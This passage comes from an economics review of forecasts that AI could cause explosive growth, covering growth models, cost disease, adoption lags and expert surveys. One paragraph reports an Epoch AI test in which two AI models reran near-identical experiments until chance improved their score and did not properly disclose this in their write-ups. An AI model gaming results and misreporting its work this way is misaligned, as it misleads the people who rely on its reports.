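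Land and other things that nobody can make more of reduce κ. Bouscasse and colleagues estimated land's importance in England at 0.54 in 1760, which would have made κ 0.46 and the sum 0.78. Machines that did all the work, including research, would not have made that economy explode. By 1860 land's importance had fallen to 0.29 and the sum would have been 1.03, barely enough. Land matters less in rich economies now, but a fast-growing population of machines would need sites, metals and electricity, and shortages of these could again limit growth. Erdil and Besiroglu complain that people who cite physical limits seldom calculate how much growth the limits would allow. The complaint is fair, but a margin of 0.32 is too small to justify ignoring those limits.

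Knowing that the condition is met is also not enough to work out when growth becomes explosive. The table starts from full automation of production, with 25% saving, 5% depreciation, κ = 1, λ = 1, β = 3 and technology improving by 1% a year. That 1% stays constant if people do the research, but if machines do it, research effort grows with output.

| Time a machine takes to produce its own cost | Growth at the start | Years until 30% growth, people do research | Years until 30% growth, machines do research |
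|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 4.3% | 141 | a little over 50 |
| 1 year | 21% | 31 | about 9 |

In this example, cheaper machines bring the date forward more than automated research does. A claim that explosive growth is near therefore needs evidence about what machines cost and produce, as well as whether they can do science.

Some forecasts rely on a smaller loop inside AI companies, in which AI improves its own software while the number of chips stays fixed. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) models the amount of AI research labour as the number of chips times the efficiency of the software, and shows that growth reaches infinity at a finite date only if λ is greater than β. This condition is harder to meet because capital does not grow in this loop. If λ is 1, software would not meet it with a β of 3, the value for the US economy, but would easily meet it with a β of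 0.2, the value for chips.

Ord adds that the usual equations exaggerate how easily growth runs to infinity. They make progress depend on a power of current ability, A, so any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. If progress is instead proportional to A · log(A), growth still speeds up forever but remains finite at every date. He argues that the physically important quantity is the time each AI system takes to help build a better one. If each round takes at least three months, at most four fit in a year, and four finite improvements cannot add up to infinity. Growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the time for each round shrinks towards zero.

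This is a good reason to distrust any predicted date for infinite output, but it doesn't prevent explosive growth. Even at 30% a year, output takes just over two and a half years to double, which is long enough for AI to complete the loop ten times if each takes three months.

*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which AI learns each task from data that production generates. More production yields more data, which makes machines better at the tasks they already do and lets them take over new ones. If firms can also accumulate capital, growth explodes in finite time, even when tasks are poor substitutes, extra data helps less and less, and capital wears out quickly. This result assumes that data never loses its value, but records of how people did a job in 2026 may be of little use once the job has changed. Without capital accumulation, automation is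 slow in the long run, and people keep a long tail of tasks because machines are not yet cheap enough at them. AI learns from production data in both cases, so a forecaster could not tell which outcome to expect from evidence that it does.

### Are machines doing the research yet?

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, bases its case for automated research on growth rates. The world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the cognitive work that AI systems can do grows more than 500 times as fast as that of people. Once AI and human cognitive work are of similar size, total research effort will grow at closer to the AI rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century of technological progress in less than ten years. If income kept pace, fitting a century of 2% growth into a decade would mean growth of about 22% a year,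 which is still below the usual threshold for explosive growth.

They expect the fastest progress in fields such as mathematics and computer science, and much less in drug development or particle physics, where experiments are slow or expensive. The economist Benjamin Jones, who reviewed Davidson's report, raised the same difficulty. If an AI system needs a bigger particle collider to test its theory, the test will have to wait until the collider is built.

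AI research is the field to watch, because AI is already good at much of the work and companies are keen to use it. The best evidence of a speed-up comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about fifteen employees. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimates that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, the ratio is 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain it.

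Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give ratios between 1.1 and 2.9, and the figure falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it. However, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop a further speed-up over the next year. The result also surprised informed people. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

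Doubling the pace of progress probably takes much more than doubling the pace of research work. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, explains that AI assistance does not give a company more chips, and that all its experiments must share the ones it has. AI therefore already helps researchers more than the headline figure suggests, and each further gain in overall speed requires a larger gain in research work unless the supply of chips also grows. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, observes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The need to share chips is one reason the acceleration might not compound.

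In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI tested whether AI could do a whole research project alone. It gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and asked them to invent a new method for the later stages of training an AI model. It compared their results with a method that people had recently published and that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, apparently by copying older techniques. Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and neither properly disclosed this in its write-up.

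Newer models that had probably seen the published method in their training data still did not match it, which suggests that the difficulty lay in carrying out an idea as well as in coming up with one. The test is limited because it compares AI with a single human method, chosen because it worked. Most human attempts at a new training method presumably fail too. Owen and Bye also describe recent progress as exceptionally fast. But *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion about the limits of AI agents, based on two case studies. The evaluations in which agents have made progress cover only narrow tasks with easily verified results, unlike much AI research.

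The findings from METR and Epoch AI are compatible, because a tool can make researchers much faster without being able to replace them. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, reports that some observers see this use of AI as the early stages of a self-improvement loop, while others see it as the use of ordinary tools in work that people direct.

AI that replaces researchers would affect economic growth very differently from AI that only helps them. In Charles Jones's model, if AI doubled every researcher's productivity and then stopped improving, the effect would be the same as doubling the number of researchers. Income would get a one-off boost, but growth would see no lasting rise. The loop in the fourth premise needs research effort to keep growing with output, so machines must be able to take over the parts of research that still depend on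 people.

### How likely the conclusion is

Davidson concluded that explosive growth and stagnation are both plausible this century, but far from certain. Erdil and Besiroglu report that he tentatively put the probability of explosive growth at 30% if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. They give about even odds that widespread automation will happen and lead to explosive growth before 2100, but warn against high confidence in that number. Their figure includes the chance that the AI never arrives, so they consider explosive growth considerably more likely than Davidson does if it does arrive. They think regulation could prevent the acceleration, but probably only if governments around the world cooperated for a long time.

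Benjamin Jones declined to give a number but thought growth of 30% very unlikely. Davidson had argued that growth has already risen tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, and might do so again. Jones answered that the ancient data are so uncertain that history is a precedent only for a rise of about three percentage points. Davidson agreed that this weakened his argument, but pointed out that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to rule out 3% growth, and would have been wrong. This is a good reason not to dismiss 30% growth out of hand, and Davidson meant to show no more than that.

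Jones and Davidson also disagreed about what people would consume after such growth. After 25 years at 30% a year, people would be about 700 times richer. Average American income today is about 100 times what a person needs to avoid starvation, so Jones argued that the world would have to invent and install far more in those 25 years than in all of history. Davidson replied that some people already consume more than $1 million a year, while the world average is about $10,000. Raising everyone to $1 million would be a hundredfold increase, or about eighteen years of 30% growth, and would not require any new kinds of goods.

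This answer works better for some goods than for others. Machines could give everyone the private tutors, doctors and lawyers that rich people have, but not a house on the same stretch of coast. Mansions and aircraft for billions of people would also take a great deal of steel, land and energy. Jones's main objection was that the things machines cannot speed up would come to dominate the economy. More self-driving cars, for example, would not get anyone across town faster.

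## Bottlenecks and delays between technology and output

Benjamin Jones's point about self-driving cars applies to whole economies. Output depends on many kinds of work, and if the kinds that improve cannot replace the kinds that don't, total output rises much less than the parts that improve most. Gains are also delayed because firms take years to reorganise around a new technology, even when it works. Some of the benefits never appear in GDP.

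### When half the work becomes free

Suppose an economy has two groups of tasks, office work and physical work, with equal weight in output. How far total output rises when office work improves depends on the elasticity of substitution σ, which measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other:

Y = (½·C^((σ−1)/σ) + ½·P^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

C is the amount of office work done and P the amount of physical work, both equal to 1 at the start. If σ is 0.5, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is −1 and the formula becomes

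Y = 2 / (1/C + 1/P)

The same formula gives the average speed of a trip with two legs of equal length. Even if a driver covers one leg instantly, the other takes as long as before, so the average speed can only double. Likewise, if office work becomes free and unlimited, 1/C falls to zero and output rises to 2P, twice its starting level.

| Office work becomes | Output if σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
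|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as productive | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 times | 1.34 | 1.82 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 1.35 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| free and unlimited | 1.35 | 2 | no limit | no limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of work is below 1, output has a ceiling and most of the gain comes early. Otherwise there is no ceiling, because enough of one kind of work can make up for any shortage of the other.

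The ceilings in the table assume that the displaced office workers do no other work. If they all took up physical work and were as good at it as the people already there, P would double too, and with σ at 0.5 output would rise fourfold. A fourfold rise over ten years is growth of 15% a year. A low elasticity therefore allows a decade of double-digit growth, but growth must eventually stop unless machines take over the remaining tasks as well.

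### Cost disease

The economist William Baumol explained why the parts of an economy where productivity grows slowly take a growing share of its spending. A string quartet takes as many players and minutes to perform as it did in Beethoven's day. But the players could do other jobs, so their pay has to keep up with wages in industries where output per worker has risen enormously. Concerts therefore become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, and the usual examples today are health care, education and government.

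In the two-group economy, suppose σ is again 0.5 and office work becomes 30% more productive every year while physical work does not improve. Total output grows by 13% in the first year, 2% in the tenth and less than 0.2% in the twentieth. Growth slows because office work's share of spending shrinks. By the time office work is ten times as productive, its share has fallen from half to 9%, so a further 30% improvement adds little to total output.

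Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, apply the idea to AI, which they treat as the latest stage of an automation process at least two centuries old. They argue that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential and hard to improve. Consistent with this, computer chips became about a million times as dense over four decades while American income per person grew at its usual pace.

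### Weak links in the American economy

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) bases a forecast on cost disease. In its model, every task is a possible weak link, because unlimited amounts of all the others cannot make up for a shortage of it. Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. They support this with an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for the elasticity between capital and labour, a related but different quantity.

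In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm gives a task to a machine as soon as the machine becomes cheaper than a person. The two cost the same at that point, so the switch itself gains nothing. The gain comes later, as machines improve faster than people do. Jones and Tonetti estimate that since 1950 machines in American private business have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, the economy would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023, even with the existing machines improving as fast as they did.

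To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list each industry's essential tasks and judge how far firms had automated them in each period. By this measure, machines did 33% of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Jones and Tonetti call the measurement heroic. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the estimated gap between machines and people shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1.

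In the model, making everything software does free and unlimited would raise American GDP by less than 1%, because software is about 2% of GDP. If AI did the same for half of all paid labour, or about a third of GDP, output would rise by less than a fifth. Both figures again assume that displaced workers stay idle. If the office workers in the second example became equally good physical workers, the same arithmetic gives a rise of almost half.

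Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures. In one, AI continues the historical pattern of automation, and growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been if the growth rate had stayed constant. In the other, machines in every industry improve as fast as machines in the computer industry have. Growth passes 6% by 2030, approaches 10% by 2040 and becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some tasks always need people. This path starts at 4.2% a year, which is already about twice the actual rate.

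The slow path depends heavily on the strength of the feedback from growth to further growth. In this model, each 1% of growth in total output leads to about 0.95% of growth in income per person, through new ideas and further automation. With population growing by 1% a year, income per person eventually grows by 19% a year. Feedback of 0.90% would lead to 9%, and feedback of 1% or more to an explosion. The data cannot distinguish such similar values, so the model is little use for predicting the very long run. Its forecast for the next few decades is less sensitive to its assumptions. If the historical pattern holds, growth follows nearly the same path for 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or 3% of tasks always need people.

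Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) treats the paper as a good example of why this happens. AI researchers expect large effects within decades or even years, while an early version of the model had output 4% higher by 2040 and any explosion detectable only after 2100. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) finds much of Jones's reasoning sensible but expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, against 13% in the fastest scenario of a later draft, because it expects automation to happen earlier than Jones allows. People can accept the arithmetic of weak links and still disagree by a factor of ten about growth, because the slow path assumes that automation continues at its historical pace.

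### Two answers from one formula

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, avoids simulating the whole economy. He starts from the observation that a cost saving on a small part of the economy is worth that part's share of GDP multiplied by the saving. If a task accounts for 1% of GDP and becomes a quarter cheaper, the economy gains about 0.25%. For AI this gives

productivity gain = share of GDP in exposed tasks × share of those worth automating × cost saving × labour's share

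The formula includes the last term because AI saves on labour, which is only part of the cost of these tasks. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares Acemoglu's inputs with those of Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who used the same formula in the same year.

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those that are profitable to automate | 23% | 50% |
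| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share, adjusted for exposure | 53.5% | 57% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

The tenfold difference comes from all three inputs, which are multiplied together. Aghion and Bunel's first input is three times Acemoglu's, their second is about twice his, and their third is one and a half times his. Acemoglu's figures imply that AI changes less than 5% of the economy in ten years, while Aghion and Bunel's imply 30%.

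*The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, 2026) explains the division between easy and hard tasks behind Acemoglu's low figures. Easy tasks, such as transcribing a recording, have a clear measure of success and a simple link between action and result. Hard tasks, such as diagnosing a cough or teaching a class, have neither, so AI can only imitate what the average person does. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, thinks difficulty is continuous and AI will keep mastering harder tasks. If he is right, the 20% and the 23% should rise every year, and estimates from 2024 will soon be out of date.

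In *AI and Growth* (2024), Aghion and Bunel also used the effects of earlier technological revolutions to estimate extra productivity growth of 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year. This is somewhat above the 0.7 points from their version of the formula.

The formula cannot settle whether growth will explode, because it works only for small changes and ignores any effect of AI on research. It rules out explosive growth whatever inputs are chosen. Even if AI could do every task, firms used it for all of them and the cost fell to zero, the formula would give a gain of only 57% with labour's share at 57%, or 4.6% a year for ten years.

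### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas argue that growth above 10% within the next 10 to 15 years is extremely unlikely, and that 4 to 5% is a much more reasonable baseline. They accept that explosive growth is possible in theory and expect AI's abilities to keep increasing rapidly, but they say double-digit growth depends on five assumptions, all of which must hold.

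In Potlogea and Ho's simulations, growth can exceed 20% when machines do only 30% of tasks. This is the best reply to the argument that growth will accelerate sharply only if automation is fast and reaches the whole economy. Partial automation may bring only a temporary burst, but a burst lasting several years would still prove Moll and Imas wrong, because their claim covers only the next 10 to 15 years.

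Rapid growth also requires people to keep spending heavily on what machines produce. If machine-made goods take a third of all spending and everything else stands still, their output must grow by 30% a year to produce overall growth of 10%. Moll and Imas describe several ways spending could move elsewhere. Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* argues that messy jobs may survive even if AI takes over most of their tasks. For example, a lawyer whose research and drafting cost nothing still has to win the client's trust and answer for mistakes. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects a growing share of spending to go on relational goods, whose value depends on the person who provides them. He compares this change to the one that moved 40% of American workers off farms. If he is right, the shift in spending will both preserve people's jobs and hold down growth.

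Erdil and Besiroglu reply that such objections tend to underestimate an AI that could replace people flexibly across a wide range of work. Many people say they prefer handmade furniture, but most buy factory-made. Forethought's podcast interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* gives a more detailed reply on scarce materials, another item on Moll and Imas's list. It describes an estimate based on input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. According to the estimate, the economy could double roughly once a year if labour were free, even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation. This is a serious answer to worries about steel and copper, but it doesn't answer the point about messy jobs, because the calculation assumes free labour.

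Moll and Imas's next requirement is that somebody buys the output and firms invest to produce it. A million AI agents would not spend wages as a million new human workers would. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas asks whether firms that foresee weak demand would keep investing if most labour income disappeared, or whether the economy might even shrink. Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) describes a related trap in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, a Bank for International Settlements working paper. Large-scale automation raises the share of output that goes into investment, which shrinks the consumer market and reduces the return on further AI innovation.

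Investment can also drive growth because it is spending, and an order for a data centre is a sale for the firms that make steel and turbines. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that AI could raise saving, both by making capital more productive and by moving wealth to people who save more of it, though people who expect to be richer later may save less now. In a model by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde of the University of Pennsylvania, annual growth is 11.7% or 2.2% depending on how saving responds to automation (EconoTimes, *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%*, 2026).

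Double-digit growth also requires that AI-assisted cyberattacks not destroy much of the economy's output. Charles Jones (2026) explains in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links make this danger worse, because if every link is essential, an attacker who breaks only one, such as the financial system, can do enormous damage. Weak links could therefore delay AI's benefits and also make its risks arrive sooner.

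Attacks are the least convincing of the five obstacles. An economy growing at 20% a year that lost a tenth of its output in one attack would recover in about seven months. To cut growth from 20% to 10%, attacks would have to permanently remove a further 8% of output every year. Fear of attacks could do more harm than the attacks if it led banks, hospitals and power companies to keep AI out of their most important systems.

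The remaining assumption is that AI automates research and so makes technology improve explosively. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares three inventions. The light bulb raised productivity growth only while it was spreading. The dynamo and the microscope had longer-lasting effects, because the dynamo led to many further inventions and the microscope improved research. Moll and Imas doubt that AI will improve research enough in time. But growth of 10% may not require this, because an economy run by cheap machines could grow that fast without any improvement in technology, provided that automation was quick and saving high.

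Five conditions must all hold, but they are not independent. AI good enough to take over research would probably also cope with messier jobs and be better at defending computer networks. The chance that all five hold is therefore higher than the product of their separate probabilities, which is 33% if each has an 80% chance and 3% if each has a 50% chance.

### Electric motors and computers

The assumption about speed can be tested against the most history. DeLong's *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology* recounts the standard example, from Paul David's study of American manufacturing. Inventors had working dynamos in the 1870s, but factories took nearly half a century to reorganise to take full advantage of electricity. In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took about two more decades to supply half.

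A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a long overhead shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to each machine. Owners had to build upwards and crowd the machines around the shaft, with those that needed the most power closest to it. The first factories to electrify mostly kept the shaft and belts and replaced the steam engine with one big motor, which saved some fuel. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own small motor, because they could then put up cheap single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order of the work. This required new buildings, new skills and new ways of managing, and few owners would tear down a working factory to make the change.

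Computers repeated the pattern more quickly. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. In the late 1990s, growth in American output per hour rose from about 1.5% a year to nearly 3%, and the surge lasted roughly a decade. AI Frontiers estimates that electricity took 40 years to absorb and computers took 20.

Both lags have the same two causes. At first the technology, however good, is too small a part of the economy to affect overall growth much. Then firms have to pay for reorganisation before they see any return. After decades of exponential improvement in chips, the computer surge added about one and a half percentage points to growth for ten years.

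### Whether AI must spread as slowly

A productivity gain of a given size adds more to annual growth if it arrives quickly. Suppose a technology will eventually make an economy 30% more productive. If the gain is spread over 40 years, as with electricity, it adds about 0.7% a year. Over 20 years, as with the computer, it adds 1.3%, and over five years it adds 5.4%. Rapid adoption could therefore produce several years of unusually fast growth even if the technology has no lasting effect on the growth rate.

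There are good reasons to expect AI to spread faster than electricity did. Most offices already have the computers and connections they need to use it. AI Frontiers adds that AI may speed up its own adoption, for instance by automating regulatory paperwork. But better models don't change the rules and habits that slow adoption. A hospital that wants AI to read its scans has to deal with medical device regulators, insurers and licensing boards, and American law has not settled who is liable when an algorithm misses a tumour.

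Adoption figures so far support the slower view. AI Frontiers reported in May 2026 that US Census Bureau data put AI implementation below 10% in most sectors. That is similar to the use of electric motors in American factories around 1900, although the current figure gives little indication of how fast adoption is rising. Individual workers seem to be ahead of their employers. Conversable Economist, an economics blog, describes surveys by Alexander Bick and colleagues in which more American than European workers use generative AI, and American users spend a larger share of their working time on it. Companies with better personnel management also tend to use AI more. This fits David's account of electricity, in which the constraint was the ability to reorganise work.

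Messer (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, makes a similar argument about today's firms. He expects no boom in the productivity data until companies use AI to build things rather than to cut costs. A firm that replaces a few clerks with a chatbot is much like a factory that replaced its steam engine but kept the belts.

Conversable Economist reports an OECD estimate that AI will add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth over the next decade if adoption is slow, and up to 1.3 points if AI spreads as fast as mobile phones did and its abilities expand. Productivity in the seven large rich economies grew by only 0.6% a year in the decade to 2023, so an extra 1.3 points would roughly triple that growth rate. That is slightly less than the gain from computers in the United States after 1995.

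AI is changing faster than electric motors did, and further changes could either lengthen or shorten the delay before it raises output. Motors changed slowly enough for an owner to design a factory around them and use it for decades. A firm that reorganises around this year's AI may have to do so again in two years, and some firms will wait for that reason. But AI may also become able to do whole jobs within the firm as it stands, which would make much of the reorganisation unnecessary. Moll and Imas's 10 to 15 years is a safe period if AI remains a tool that people must learn to work with, but much less safe if AI can learn to do jobs the way the firm already does them.

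### Gains that GDP misses

Even when AI makes people better off, measured output may not rise as much. GDP records goods and services at the prices people pay for them. It leaves out consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they did pay, which can be very large for a service that is nearly free. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) includes a separate column for consumer surplus in its table of published forecasts. The first two forecasts listed, from Goldman Sachs and from Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, treat growth and jobs very differently, and the Goldman Sachs forecast has no figure for consumer surplus.

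A family that replaces a $2,000-a-year tutor with an equally good AI tutor for $240 a year has $1,760 more to spend on other things. If statisticians treat the AI tutor as a cheaper version of the same service, they record an 88% fall in price and no change in the amount of tutoring. If they treat it as a different product, they record a large fall in tutoring and a small rise in software, even though the children learn just as much. GDP then drops until the family spends the $1,760 and the tutor finds other work.

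People may also choose to take their gains as free time. If AI made everyone 25% more productive per hour and everyone moved from a five-day week to a four-day one, output would not change. A cheap drug that prevented an expensive disease could lower GDP by reducing spending on hospitals.

The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) explains that GDP can also overstate AI's immediate contribution, because it counts huge spending on equipment, while understating the wider gains in productivity. Firms often record the cost of training a model or refining its data as a running expense, although the result is a lasting asset. The accounts also treat a chip as an ordinary component and ignore the intellectual property inside it. A central bank that misreads these numbers might raise interest rates too far or cut them too early.

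Mismeasurement on the scale economists usually discuss could hide a decade of good growth, but not explosive growth. De Long's generous allowance for new goods since 1800 adds about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth. To make growth of 30% look like 3%, statisticians would have to miss 27 percentage points every year, almost forty times as much. They would also have to overlook the new power stations, houses and aircraft, which they can count without knowing their prices.

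## What economists, forecasters and AI developers expect

Published forecasts of how much AI will add to economic growth range from less than a tenth of a percentage point a year to enough to double the economy every year. The lowest come from economists who add up the savings from AI task by task, and the highest come from people in or close to AI companies. A few people on each side have bet money on the outcome.

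### From 0.07 points to doubling every year

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) collects several of the low estimates. In one, Alexander Arnon of the Penn Wharton Budget Model expects AI to make American GDP 1.5% larger by 2035 and 3.7% larger by 2075. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, has guessed at an extra half a percentage point of growth a year. The economist Gad Levanon expects total growth of 3 to 4% a year through 2031 if there is no recession, according to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth* (2026).

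The table puts these and other predictions on one scale. Where a forecaster gives total growth, the last column subtracts 2 percentage points, roughly the normal American growth rate.

| Forecaster | Prediction | Extra growth (points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Daron Acemoglu | Productivity 0.66% higher after ten years | 0.07 |
| Alexander Arnon | GDP 1.5% larger by 2035 | 0.15 |
| Tyler Cowen | Half a point a year | 0.5 |
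| OECD | Faster productivity growth for ten years in the countries most exposed to AI | 0.4–1.3 |
| Gad Levanon | Growth of 3–4% through 2031 | 1–2 |
| Ben Moll and Alex Imas | 4–5% as a baseline for the next 10–15 years | 2–3 |
| Dario Amodei | Growth could reach 10–15% | 8–13 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Growth could reach 30% or more within a decade | 28 or more |
| Sholto Douglas | Economic doublings in the 2030s | 98 |

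The highest number is 1,400 times the lowest, but this exaggerates the disagreement because Acemoglu and Arnon give their best estimates, whereas Amodei and Aschenbrenner say what could happen. Someone can think 30% growth is possible and still expect 3%. Douglas goes further and advises people to plan for doublings, in a post that Elon Musk endorsed.

Moll and Imas suggest that AI insiders predict such high growth mainly because they extrapolate from their own surroundings, where everything is changing quickly, to the rest of the economy. Wishful thinking and the elegant mathematics of growth theory may also contribute. This may well be true of some people, but it only explains why they might be wrong, and the same people would be the first to see a real acceleration.

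Business-cycle forecasters expect nothing unusual. In a December 2026 poll of macroeconomists, described in Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026), most saw little risk of a recession soon, and the most common guess for when the next one would start was 2029 or later. They thought the most likely cause would be a collapse in AI spending.

### A survey of five groups

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues ran the most detailed survey on the question. Their final sample had 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public. In most results, they group the company employees and policy researchers together as "AI experts".

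The questionnaire took eight hours on average, and only 147 of the 4,866 invited experts finished it. The economists who finished were younger and more often European than those invited, though reweighting the answers to correct for this made little difference. Only two of these economists came from the list of Nobel laureates and other famous names.

Respondents first estimated the probability of three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do nearly all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive wherever people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, including all the work of paralegals and clerks, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if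 AI is as cheap and reliable at it as people are today.

On average, economists gave slow progress a 39% chance, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%. Superforecasters gave rapid progress a 13% chance, and the public 18%. Respondents then forecast US growth, first taking everything into account and then assuming each scenario. The table gives the median forecasts.

| Group | 2025–29, all considered | 2025–29, rapid AI progress | 2045–49, all considered | 2045–49, rapid AI progress |
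|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

All four groups expected growth to stay near the 2.4% it had averaged over the previous five years. Their forecasts are still more optimistic than most official and private ones for 2025–29, which are close to 2%. Economists who expected AI to improve a great deal without raising growth much mostly cited slow adoption, ageing populations and shortages of power and chips.

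The median AI expert in the survey expected the same growth up to 2030 as the median economist, although predictions of double-digit growth may be common among prominent AI insiders. Even assuming rapid AI progress, the AI experts gave only a 10% chance that growth would average more than 6.5% over the five years. However, the sample is small, and people at AI companies who expect the economy to be unrecognisable by 2030 may have been less willing to spend a day on a questionnaire.

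Economists expect that rapid AI progress would raise growth in the late 2040s to 3.5%, which is below the 4.1% average of 1951 to 1973. The economy of 2050 would then be about 25% larger than they otherwise expect. They are very unsure about the growth rate, with a typical 80% range of 1 to 7%, but explosive growth is far above that range.

### What the disagreement is about

Tom Cunningham, whose table of published forecasts includes both economists and AI insiders, concluded that people disagree mainly about how good AI will get. Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from their own data, after splitting the variation in economists' growth forecasts for 2025–29 into four parts.

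| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Only the second and fourth rows measure disagreement, and 98% of it is about the economic effects of a given level of AI.

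A rough calculation shows why the last row is so small. A quarter of economists gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and a quarter gave it 20% or more. Their median forecasts imply that rapid progress adds only about one percentage point to growth, so 13 points of extra probability raise expected growth by just 0.13 points. The economists' growth forecasts assuming rapid progress differed by much more, with a gap of 1.6 points between the lower quartile of 2.9% and the upper quartile of 4.5%.

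The result therefore depends on economists' belief that very capable AI would change growth only modestly. If they thought rapid progress meant 30% growth, the same 13-point difference in probability would change expected growth by nearly four percentage points, and they would disagree about growth mainly because they disagreed about how good AI will get. Karger and colleagues have shown what divides economists from one another, but too few people with Aschenbrenner's views took part to show what divides him from a typical economist.

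The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts and superforecasters had both underestimated AI's progress on three well-known benchmarks, so the 14% probability given to rapid progress may be too low. In a similar survey, Bayesian Investor, a blogger and one of the superforecasters, gave rapid progress 49%, moderate progress 48% and slow progress 3%. Combining those probabilities with the economists' growth forecasts for each scenario raises expected growth from 2.5% to only 2.9%. Even certainty about rapid progress would raise it only to 3.3%, so proof that AI is improving quickly would not by itself lead these economists to predict an economic boom.

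### Whether anyone took the rapid scenario literally

The forecasts for 2025–29 are a poor test because the scenario describes what AI can do by the end of 2030, so most of the effect on growth would come later. The forecasts for 2045–49 are more informative because by then AI would have been better than people at most tasks for at least fifteen years.

Economists' other answers suggest that many were imagining a milder scenario than the one they were given, or expected adoption to be extremely slow. Assuming rapid progress, they predicted that in 2050 people would use generative AI for 62% of working hours and unemployment would be 6%. They also expected white-collar jobs to make up 20% of the labour force, almost exactly their share in 2025, even though AI in that scenario would long have been able to do all clerical and paralegal work as cheaply as people.

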